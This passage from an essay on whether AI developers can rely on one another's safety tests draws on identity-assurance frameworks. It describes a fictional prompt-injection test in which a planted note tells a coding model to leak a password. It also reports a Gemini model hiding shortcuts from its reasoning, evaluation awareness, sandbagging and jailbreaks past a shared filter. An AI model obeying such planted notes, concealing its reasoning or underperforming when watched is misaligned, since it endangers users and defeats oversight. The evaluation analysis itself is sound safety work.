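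Felstead argues that companies could go further by dealing directly with one another to test models jointly, report accidents and near misses, or share computing power for safety work. He cites the 2025 exchange as an example of joint testing, though he thinks fear of competition law may discourage companies from collaborating.

### Government institutes

Government institutes that test AI models have made broader promises to share. At the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, participants committed to sharing research, domestic evaluation results, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools, all "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what this might mean for the British and American institutes, which have closer access to the leading developers than most others.

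In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with each institute running its own set of tests. This gave two assessments of each model, as the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic had. It could not show how much two teams' results would differ if they ran the same test, which a relying party would most want to know before skipping a test of its own.

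Thurnherr sorts information by how risky it would be to share with the whole network. She would share evaluation standards and the software for running evaluations by default. She is more cautious about detailed methods, because techniques for bringing out a dangerous ability could also help someone misuse a model. She thinks results need case-by-case decisions even after a model's release, and she would not normally share them with the network before then, although an institute might share them with a trusted ally.

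She is cautious about early results mainly because of competition. A rival company or country could learn from a leaked result which lines of research are promising. The institutes also depend on developers' goodwill for much of their access, and a company whose secrets spread might stop cooperating. Two competing developers sharing results would have at least as much reason to worry, since each result would go directly to a rival.

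Thurnherr also doubts that institutes should always avoid duplicating work. In a young field, several of them should examine some of the same results and methods, or all may make the same mistake. OpenAI's jailbreak test, for example, contained grading errors, and if five companies had relied on the uncorrected scores, all five would have been wrong about Claude. A circle of trust would therefore need to repeat some tests deliberately, even if its members trusted one another.

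### A deal that fell through in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have completed a second exchange in 2026, and no other pair of developers appears to have carried out a similar one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to agreeing on one. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, gives the main terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's released models, but not to its unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data.

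OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's AI reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for investors, guesses at the reasons. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A competitor's written warning might also count against a company in court if the company released the model anyway.

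There is no direct evidence that any of these reasons was decisive, but the companies had already quarrelled over access. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025, the same month the two companies published their joint exercise. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by letting programmers use Claude while building new GPT models.

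Even if the companies had signed, they would again have tested each other's models rather than relied on each other's results. The draft also excluded unreleased models, so a warning would have come too late to affect the decision to release a model.

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this to airlines cooperating on safety but did not describe any exchange of test results.

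## What a developer would have to document about a safety test

A developer could not judge from a score alone whether to rely on another company's safety test. It would also need an evaluation record, a document that accompanies the result and describes how the testers obtained it, much as Liberty's authentication context described a login. The record could follow the five parts of Liberty's form, and since 2025 several groups have published reporting standards that cover some of the same topics.

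Liberty's form allowed blank fields, but an evaluation record would work better if every field required an answer, even if the answer was "not tested", "not known" or "withheld". The record would also have to describe one test of one model, not the developer's usual methods.

### Identification: which system the developer tested

Under Liberty, identification covered how a provider had tied a person to an account. In an evaluation record, it would tie the result to a particular AI system, which requires more than the model's name. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers would state whether they tested the exact version they released and, if not, estimate how much the two versions differ in ability. Earlier versions are often less capable, so an early test may understate the danger.

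The record would also list the safeguards that were active during the test. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it for a user who gets past the refusal. Testers can switch the safeguards off to estimate what such a user would learn, but doing so does not always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues point to two of OpenAI's tests in which o1 did better with safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages a model's abilities. A developer relying on the test would therefore want the results both with and without safeguards.

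The issuing developer would also have to document the system prompt and the tools used in the test, because a relying developer will probably change them. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI's models did much better as maths tutors once OpenAI included a developer message. Tools can matter even more, since a test of a model that could only write text is little help to a company that plans to give the model access to its customers' email.

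### Training history

Two models can produce the same test result for different reasons, and sometimes only their training explains the difference. Testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

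A tester who counted only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. At least part of that improvement would have been a change in what the model wrote about its behaviour, and a relying developer could not have discovered this even from the full reasoning. The record therefore needs a field for whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the model's written reasoning. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

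Usually only the issuing developer could fill in this field, and it might give a wrong answer in good faith. A company that had made Google's mistake without noticing would truthfully report that it knew of no such penalty. The answer would be more useful if the company also described how it had looked for one, for example by comparing the shortcuts a model took with those the model mentioned.

### Authentication method: how strong the test was

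An airline could use Liberty's form to tell a three-character password from a long one. For a safety test, a developer would similarly have to document how hard the testers tried and how accurately they measured what happened.

Testers who ask a model for something once, in plain words, will often find less of what it can do than testers who spend weeks on prompts, supply tools and keep the best of several attempts. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques such as these raised a model's scores to levels comparable to those of much larger models. They ask developers to list the techniques they used and, for full marks, to state the limits they set on the model's time and output. In their invented example, six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation and take the best of five answers to each question. A developer relying on the test could compare this entry with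 the effort it would expect from a real attacker.

The format of a test can also change its result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of a test in which models find faults in virology experiments. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The single-choice version may have been too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

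Readers also need a baseline to interpret the scores. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, readers of Google's report would have learned that Gemini was improving, but not that it had reached expert level.

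The record should name the grader and give its error rate, because a faulty grader can make a model look better or worse than it is, as OpenAI found when it tested Claude. Automatic graders can also favour models from their own family, according to research cited by McCaslin and colleagues, who ask developers to state whether they compared an automatic grader with human experts or another automatic grader, and how often the two agreed.

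### Technical protection: whether the test stayed secret

Technical protection in Liberty's form mostly concerned whether a thief could copy a user's key. In a safety test, the questions are what must be kept secret. A model trained on them may have memorized the answers, in which case its score will overstate its ability. Leaked questions can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model trained on a staged temptation and the approved response may behave well in that scenario but badly in a new one.

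The record would give the date the test questions were first published and describe any search the developer made for them in its training data. Keeping the questions from developers altogether is safer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that does this, starting with models that handle both images and text.

A model may also recognise a test it has never seen before, and its good behaviour may then not carry over to ordinary use. Testers can report how often this seems to happen. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers) used a second model to judge how often Gemini was aware that it was in an evaluation. Such a grader relies mostly on what the tested model writes, so the reported rate will be too low if training has taught the model to leave things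 out of its reasoning. This is another reason to record how the developer trained the model.

### Operational protection: who ran the test

This was the least detailed part of Liberty's form, but an evaluation record would need much more here because the developer issuing it has a stake in the result. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a template that covers most of what is missing. It includes who the auditors were, how the developer chose them and who paid them. It also includes what access they had, including whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and how much time, money and computing power they could use. Auditors concerned about privacy could describe their backgrounds as a group, without giving names.

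Brundage and colleagues would also regulate the relationship between auditors and developers. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. An evaluation record could help prevent this if it listed every tester the developer had engaged on the same question and any versions of the test the developer had run but not reported. The drug industry shows why this matters. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

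Testers also need time to think about their results. McCaslin and colleagues ask how long the developer allowed for interpretation before it released the model. If the results arrived the night before the launch, another developer relying on the test should probably give its conclusion less weight, even if the test itself was thorough.

### Governing agreements: who may rely on the result

Liberty's last part consisted of links to contracts. An evaluation record could link to its legal terms in the same way, but it should also state in plain words who may rely on the result, for what purpose and until when. It should also say who could edit or withhold the result.

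A test's purpose depends on the danger that the testers had in mind. One example in McCaslin and colleagues is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 that wants to make a dangerous pathogen. Even if a test found that a model would not help this group, the model might still help a trained virologist. The developer should also decide what each result would mean before running the test, because it could otherwise set the threshold so that its model passed. In the same example, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score means that more tests are needed.

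An expiry date on a test result might not be much use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. Staufer and colleagues suggest naming the changes that would make a result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new use for the model. Developers relying on the result would need to read these conditions closely, since many would fine-tune the model or put it to a new use straight away.

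OpenAI's contracts already give it a say in what outside assessors publish, and other members of a circle would want to know when a developer had used this power. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. The record could list each change the developer had requested, so readers could judge whether it corrected an error or influenced a conclusion. If the developer suppressed the whole report, there would be no record to read. Members might therefore have to register each test before it began, so that the others would notice if a result never appeared.

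### A fictional record

Suppose a developer called Alder sells access to a model, Alder 3, and another developer, Birch, wants to build a programming assistant on it. Birch worries about hidden instructions. An attacker might plant a note in a shared file that tells the model to send the user's password to an outside address, and the model might obey. Alder has tested for this and offers Birch the record below, which is invented for this example.

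| Part | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Identification | We tested the version of Alder 3 that we released on 2 March, with our standard system prompt for coding, a command line and web access. Our separate filter for hidden instructions was off. We know of no reward or penalty in training that depended on written reasoning, and we looked for one by comparing actions with reasoning in 500 tasks. |
| Authentication method | Two testers spent three weeks writing hidden instructions. We ran 300 trials, each with a different file that we picked at random from a larger collection. Alder 3 never sent the password. Our previous model sent it in 12 of 300 trials. A program searched outgoing traffic for the password, and it caught 45 of 50 leaks that we had planted to check it. We have no human baseline because this is not a test of skill. |
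| Technical protection | We have never published the files or used them in training. A second model judged that Alder 3 suspected a test in 27 of the 300 trials. |
| Operational protection | Our own staff ran the test. An outside firm, which we paid, spent four days reading the transcripts but did not repeat any trials. |
| Governing agreements | Members of the circle may rely on this result for coding assistants with the same tools, until they fine-tune the model or until 2 September, whichever comes first. The firm needed our approval to publish its comments. We asked it to correct one date. |

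A result of no failures in 300 trials rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. Suppose that Alder 3 would really send the password in 1% of such trials. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through all 300 without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so it would get a perfect score in about one of every 20 such tests. A model that failed 0.5% of the time would get a perfect score in about 22% of them. To rule out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, Alder would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

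Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how Birch's customers will use the product. If they opened 100,000 files with hidden instructions in a year, that rate would mean 1,000 stolen passwords.

Birch can use other entries to adjust the limit. The program missed a tenth of the planted leaks, and if it missed real leaks equally often, the limit would rise to about 1.1%. Birch might also discard the 27 trials in which Alder 3 seemed to suspect a test, leaving 273. With both corrections, the limit is about 1.2%.

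These changes are small, but a lack of independence between trials could make a large one. Suppose that Alder had used only 30 files and run each ten times. A model that resists a file once will probably resist it again, so Birch might learn little more from the 300 trials than from 30, and 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 9.5%. A record that gave only the total number of trials would hide this. NIST's AI 800-3 describes a statistical method that can account for differences between questions. NIST tried it on results from 22 language models and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

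The 1% limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. Alder's two testers wrote the hidden instructions, and a determined attacker might write better ones. Birch might give the model access to email, which Alder did not. More trials of the same kind would not help with either problem. The 12 failures of Alder's previous model show that the instructions could fool at least one model, but not how Alder 3 would respond to better ones.

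### What the reporting standards cover

Alder would find many of these fields in existing standards, although those standards were not written for developers that want to rely on one another's results. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM's 28 criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Staufer and colleagues based their audit card on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews. The table compares the two with the parts of an evaluation record.

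| Part of the record | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Audit cards, by Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Model version and active safeguards | Whether the test covered the model alone or also the software around it |
| Authentication method | Elicitation, grading, number of runs, uncertainty and human baselines | Procedures and the meaning of scores, with technical detail left to other guidance |
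| Technical protection | No criterion for leaked questions or recognition of the test | Not among the six main features |
| Operational protection | Graders' qualifications and the time allowed for interpretation | Auditors' expertise, access, resources, selection and pay |
| Governing agreements | Which results would show that an ability is present or absent | What would make the result obsolete, and whether anyone will repeat the test |

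A record that combined the two would still have gaps. STREAM covers training that a developer used as a safeguard or to prepare a model for a test, so an accidental penalty like Google's could go unreported. Neither standard has a main heading for who may rely on a result. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects such as cyberattacks. STREAM's criteria apply only to the reporting, so a developer could satisfy them with a badly designed test if the report gave readers enough information to see the flaws.

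*Eval Factsheets* (2025) sets out a questionnaire about the test itself, covering context, scope, structure, method and alignment. The paper applies it to three well-known benchmarks, including HumanEval, which tests programming. A completed factsheet would resemble one of Liberty's standing documents. Alder could write one for its password test and link to it from the record of every model that took the test, but it would still have to report separately what happened in each run.

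Government guidance has concentrated on automated benchmarks. NIST invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*) and does not appear to have published a final version. Princeton commented that the draft deals mainly with what models can do, and urged NIST to give more weight to reliability because accuracy alone is not enough. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, the interpretation of results, or tests of AI agents. It notes that many of its practices apply to agent tests, but refers readers to other guidance for them. The document would give Birch limited help, because Alder's test is an attack on an agent.

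### How much developers report

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven.

No single report came close to combining the best parts of all three. Anthropic's report met or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, Google's at most 5 of the 19 that applied, and OpenAI's 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The companies could therefore improve their reports considerably by adopting one another's practices.

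Some of the seven unmet criteria cover information that a relying developer would badly need. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for a plan.

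Reed and colleagues judged the reports by a standard that they had helped to write and that did not exist when the companies published. However, they sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) offers some support for this. It has sections on elicitation and on independent outside testing. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, which STREAM does not cover.

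Information about the testers is even scarcer. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside testers, giving each component of the audit card 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on the limitations of the work (1.30), followed by what the testers had examined (1.25) and how (1.15). They averaged only 0.35 on access and resources. On integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the auditors, the average was 0.15, because 17 of the 20 reports had nothing and the other three had only a little. The scores measure only what a report discloses, so a report could earn full marks on the review component by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

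### Details too dangerous or valuable to share

Developers have good reasons for some of these omissions. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may keep elicitation methods private for commercial as well as safety reasons. A published sample question might reveal something dangerous about a pathogen, or end up in the training data of later models.

Developers could often remove the dangerous parts of a question and still show how hard it is. McCaslin and colleagues invented a question about modifying a pathogen and blacked out the pathogen's name and the trait to be enhanced. The reader can still see that the model had to supply a detailed laboratory protocol in four parts. Publishing one question is also much less likely to contaminate training data than publishing the whole test.

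Details of elicitation are harder to redact usefully, since the sensitive ones may be those that show whether the testers did a good job. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show everything to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the developer's report. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that audits produce a summary or redacted version for the public and a full report for the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators.

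A circle of trust could add a level of access between the public's and the assessor's. Members could see the model version, the safeguards, the number of trials, the grader's error rate and the terms of the testers' engagement. These details would reveal fairly little to an attacker or a rival. Members could also see how many people had worked on elicitation and for how long. Only the assessor would see the prompts, the jailbreaks and the full set of questions.

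Alder would have to split its training history in the same way. It could easily tell Birch that it knew of no penalty on written reasoning. But the evidence for this would be in its training code and logs, which few companies would show to a competitor, so an assessor would have to examine them on Birch's behalf.

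## How another developer would decide whether to rely on a result

Under Liberty, a relying party rated the harm that a mistaken login could do, used that rating to determine the assurance level it needed, and accepted only credentials at that level or above. A developer that received another company's evaluation record could likewise start by working out what would happen if the result were wrong.

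### From harm to assurance level

The method came from the US government's *E-Authentication Guidance for Federal Agencies* (Bolten, 2003), which told agencies to rate six kinds of harm that a mistaken login might cause. Cutler adapted its table for Liberty. In the version below, each column gives the worst harm for which that level is suitable.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
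| Confidence in the user's identity | Little or none | Some | High | Very high |
| Example | Reading product documentation on a site that requires registration | Changing the address on an insurance policy | Sending confidential papers to the patent office | Dispensing a controlled drug |
| Inconvenience, distress or lost reputation | Minimum | Moderate | Substantial | High |
| Financial loss or liability | Minimum | Moderate | Substantial | High |
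| Harm to an agency's programmes or the public interest | None | Minimum | Moderate | High |
| Release of sensitive information | None | Minimum | Substantial | High |
| Personal safety | None | None | Minimum | Substantial or high |
| Civil or criminal violations | None | Minimum | Substantial | High |

The worst possible harm determines the level. In Bolten's example, a medical procedure needs Level 4 if misuse of someone's credentials could cause serious injury or death, even if every other consequence would be slight. Bolten used only three grades of harm, so a moderate financial loss fitted both Level 2 and Level 3, and agencies had to choose from context. Liberty added another grade, "substantial", which separated the two levels.

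The rule can give strange results when a serious harm is unlikely. A stranger who logged in as a traveller and saw her flight times would usually do little damage, but a stalker could use them to find her, so on a strict reading the airline would need Level 4 to show them. Bolten's guidance lets an agency consider how likely a harm is as well as how bad, and change its procedure to make the harm less likely. The airline could leave the times off the page and mail them to the address it already has. Similarly, a developer with weak evidence about a model could give the model fewer tools.

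Cutler also expected the relying party to confirm that a certified provider had issued the credential and that the credential was valid. If it did not, its reliance was not considered reasonable under the framework's rules.

### Asking for a minimum

Once an airline knew what it needed, it could put this in its login request. OASIS (2005) let a relying party list acceptable types of login in order of preference and choose one of four comparisons:

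- **Exact:** the login must match one of the types on the list. This is the default.
- **Minimum:** it must be at least as strong as one of them.
- **Better:** it must be stronger than any of them.
- **Maximum:** it must be as strong as possible without exceeding at least one of them.

If the identity provider can't meet the request, it must return an error. An airline that asked for at least a password sent over an encrypted connection could accept a smartcard login without having listed smartcards.

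The weakness is that the standard lets the identity provider judge how strong a login is, with the words "as deemed by the responder". An exact request avoids this problem but can be too rigid. In *RequestedAuthnContext exact comparison*, a post to the OASIS mailing list, Tom asked whether a different type of login would satisfy an exact request if both sides considered it equally strong. The standard's wording suggests that it would not.

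An AI developer could not safely copy the minimum request, because the issuing developer would then judge whether its own test had been strong enough. The relying developer would do better to ask for things it could check. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains some possible wording for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Code is voluntary, and developers of the most advanced models can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. It says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and it suggests qualifications for testers such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field.

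Some of the Code's other requirements are harder to turn into numbers. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and must give the model tools like those it will have once it is in use. Birch, the fictional company that wants to build on Alder's model, could easily check whether Alder's testers had spent 20 days on the work, but would need an expert to judge whether they were as skilled as potential misusers.

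### Decisions that could rest on another developer's result

The minimum depends on what Birch wants to do with the result. If Alder publishes its model's weights and Birch fine-tunes them for a product, most test results lose much of their value because Birch has changed the model. The result of a test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss would stay useful for longer. If Alder's own experts had tried to fine-tune the model for cyberattacks and failed, Birch's fine-tuning for customer service would probably not produce that ability by accident. The result would still be only as good as Alder's attempt, and someone might later find a better method.

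Birch's decision would also have limited effect on misuse, because criminals can download the published weights whether or not Birch builds a product. Birch should therefore mainly consider harm to its own customers and any new access that the product provides. A finding that the model could help with a cyberattack would matter a great deal to Alder before publication. Afterwards, Birch might care more about whether the model leaks customers' data.

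If Birch accesses Alder's model through an API instead, it has the strongest reason to rely on Alder for tests with the safeguards off, because it probably could not run those itself. For the other tests, Birch could use Alder's record to choose which to repeat.

Birch might also use Alder's model to grade its own safety tests. A biased grader could distort every result it graded, but Birch could check for bias fairly easily by having people mark a few hundred of the same answers, so it would have little reason to take Alder's word for the grader's accuracy. Birch also wouldn't care much whether the model could design a pathogen, because it would use the model only to mark answers.

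A shared safeguard is a harder case. Suppose Alder offers other developers a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and a test showing that it catches 98% of them. The filter is separate from Alder's model, so some of the evidence carries over to Birch's. But Birch's users may phrase their questions differently, and its model may give dangerous answers in a form the filter has never encountered. Birch would have to retest the filter with its own model. If several companies adopted the filter without retesting it, one successful jailbreak might work against all of them.

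Finally, Birch might want to skip a test on its own model because Alder's model had passed. Usually this makes no sense, because Alder's result is about a different model. Skipping the test is easier to justify if both models come from the same weights, or if Birch's model is clearly less capable.

Lower ability is a reason to expect less dangerous skill, but not better behaviour. A model that cannot write working attack code is less useful to a criminal, but it may still lie or flatter its users. In the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, the order of the models changed from test to test, so a developer could not have predicted a model's behaviour from a general ranking of ability.

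### The EU rule on similar models

The EU Code already allows developers to make this kind of argument. It normally requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, but makes an exception for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control.

The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. Second, the developer must have "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

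The new model must then meet three more:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the new model more dangerous.

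The exception's conditions require less than proof of comparable safety, although Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". The conditions depend partly on what the developer knows and can foresee, and a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment. But the developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it does not know about the reference model.

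The visibility condition matters most for competitors. The European Commission assumes that a developer can see enough of its own models. It assumes this of another company's model only if the developer has all the information needed to do the full assessment itself, including the model's weights. Birch could try to show another way that it knew enough about Alder's model, but API access and an evaluation record would be a weak basis. Published weights would help, though Birch might still lack details of the model's training and safeguards.

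Under Liberty's arrangement, by contrast, an airline could accept a portal's login without seeing the traveller's passport or the portal's security policies. Under the Code, a developer can be sure of meeting the visibility condition only when it could do the assessment itself. The exception can therefore save a company work, but it does little for one that has to trust a competitor.

The exception suits related models from one company much better. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models as an example. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little extra to do for those two. The benchmark condition also excludes a model that is substantially more capable than its reference model, so a developer could not normally use the exception for a model that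 advanced the state of the art.

A developer that uses the exception still has to identify the model's risks and run the benchmarks, though it need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

In the Code's preamble, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. The preamble also mentions possible agreements to share information, but not accepting one another's results. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations, which would be few enough for a circle of trust.

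### Four levels of assurance for audits

Birch could have more confidence in Alder's result if an auditor had checked it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much an audit can establish, with estimates of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor might miss | Feasible |
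|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks; API access to several versions and some internal information | Standard tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks. | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; logs, internal documents, staff interviews and some access to the model's internals | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules. | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
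| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | The company has carried out no large training runs in secret. | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat. | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

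The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

As with Liberty's levels, the grade measures confidence in a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is favorable. A Level 4 login shows who a customer is, but not whether she has paid her bills. Similarly, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards were very poor, so Birch would have to read the conclusion as well as the grade.

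Liberty's Level 1 let users vouch for themselves, but AAL-1 requires an outside auditor, so a developer's report on its own model would fall below AAL-1. Even at AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. AAL-2 would probably be much more useful to Birch, because the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one in use.

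Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. If five developers each commissioned an AAL-1 audit of the same model, they would spend a total of $1.5 million to $3 million. They might be able to share one AAL-2 audit for that money and learn more from it.

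The AALs have no equivalent of Liberty's table of harms. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but otherwise leave the choice open. If developers borrowed Liberty's table, a finding that a model could not help make a biological weapon would require Level 4, because many people might die if it were false. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-4. If the stakes were very high, even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who expected the audited company to exploit every chance to cheat, as a competitor might well do.

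Liberty's rule, applied strictly, would forbid relying on any result about a catastrophic danger. But if Birch refused to rely on Alder's test, it would have to use its own, which could also miss the danger. It is more useful to compare the risk that remains after Alder's test with the level to which Birch could reduce it by doing more work.

### How much risk a pass leaves

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Birch wants to use Alder's next model, Alder 4, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it has some dangerous ability. Alder's test detects the ability in 80% of models that have it and correctly clears 95% of models that do not. Alder 4 passes the test.

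Among 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the ability, and the test would miss 20 of them. Of the 900 safe models, 855 would pass. In total, 875 models would pass and 20 of those would be dangerous, so the chance that Alder 4 is dangerous after passing is 20/875, or about 2.3%. If weak elicitation cut the detection rate to 40%, the test would miss 60 dangerous models, and the chance after a pass would be 60/915, or about 6.6%.

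The table adds some other problems that Birch might worry about. Each row after the second changes one thing about the original test.

| Situation | Chance that Alder 4 is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% |
| It passes the original test | 2.3% |
| Weak elicitation halves the detection rate | 6.6% |
| There is a one in five chance that Alder would report a pass whatever it found | 4.0% |
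| There is a one in five chance that Alder tested a different version, whose result says nothing about this one | 3.8% |
| Birch runs a second test that is just as good and independent of the first, and Alder 4 passes again | 0.5% |

In this example, a weak test reported honestly leaves more risk than a good test from a company with a one in five chance of hiding a bad result. Different numbers could easily reverse this order. If Alder hid every bad result, a pass would leave the risk unchanged at 10%. Still, Birch should probably examine Alder's elicitation at least as closely as its honesty.

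The last row shows the most that a second test of this quality would add. If Birch used the same prompts and grader as Alder, its test might miss the ability for the same reason. In the worst case, it would pass every model that Alder's test had passed, and the risk would stay at 2.3%.

Birch can use these figures to decide whether its own test is worth the money. Suppose the test would cost $500,000 and would catch 80% of the dangerous models that Alder's test had missed. If a model has passed Alder's test, Birch's test has about a 1.8% chance of revealing a danger (80% of 2.3%). Ignoring the cost of false alarms, the test pays for itself if the harm it prevents would cost more than about $27 million. If Alder's elicitation was weak, the threshold falls to about $9.5 million. Birch might therefore rely on Alder's result for a product that could cause at most $5 million of damage, but run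 its own test before giving the model control of a bank's payments.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. A developer that started at 30% would still estimate the risk at 8.3% after the original test, while one that started at 1% would estimate it at 0.2%. Two members of a circle could read the same record and reasonably reach different decisions, so a circle should not require all its members to accept a result. Liberty's relying parties also set their own levels.

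The detection rate is also hard to know. Alder could estimate it by training models with a known hidden ability and checking how often its testers found that ability. Without such evidence, Birch would have to guess the rate from the description of the elicitation. Birch could then repeat the calculation with a pessimistic guess and see whether its decision changed.

### One grade or several

A circle of trust could save its members work by giving each record a single grade, as Liberty did for logins. The US government also used a single grade, but *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Garcia and Fenton, 2017) replaced it with separate levels for the identity check, the login and the statement an identity provider sends to a relying party.

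NIST (2022) later explained the problem with the old Level 2, which combined at best a medium-strength identity check with an account protected only by a password. A relying party could learn from the grade that it could have "some confidence" in the user's identity, but not that the password was the weak part. The old Levels 1 and 2 were also more alike than they looked, since the biggest difference in how users logged in was a minimum password length of eight characters instead of six.

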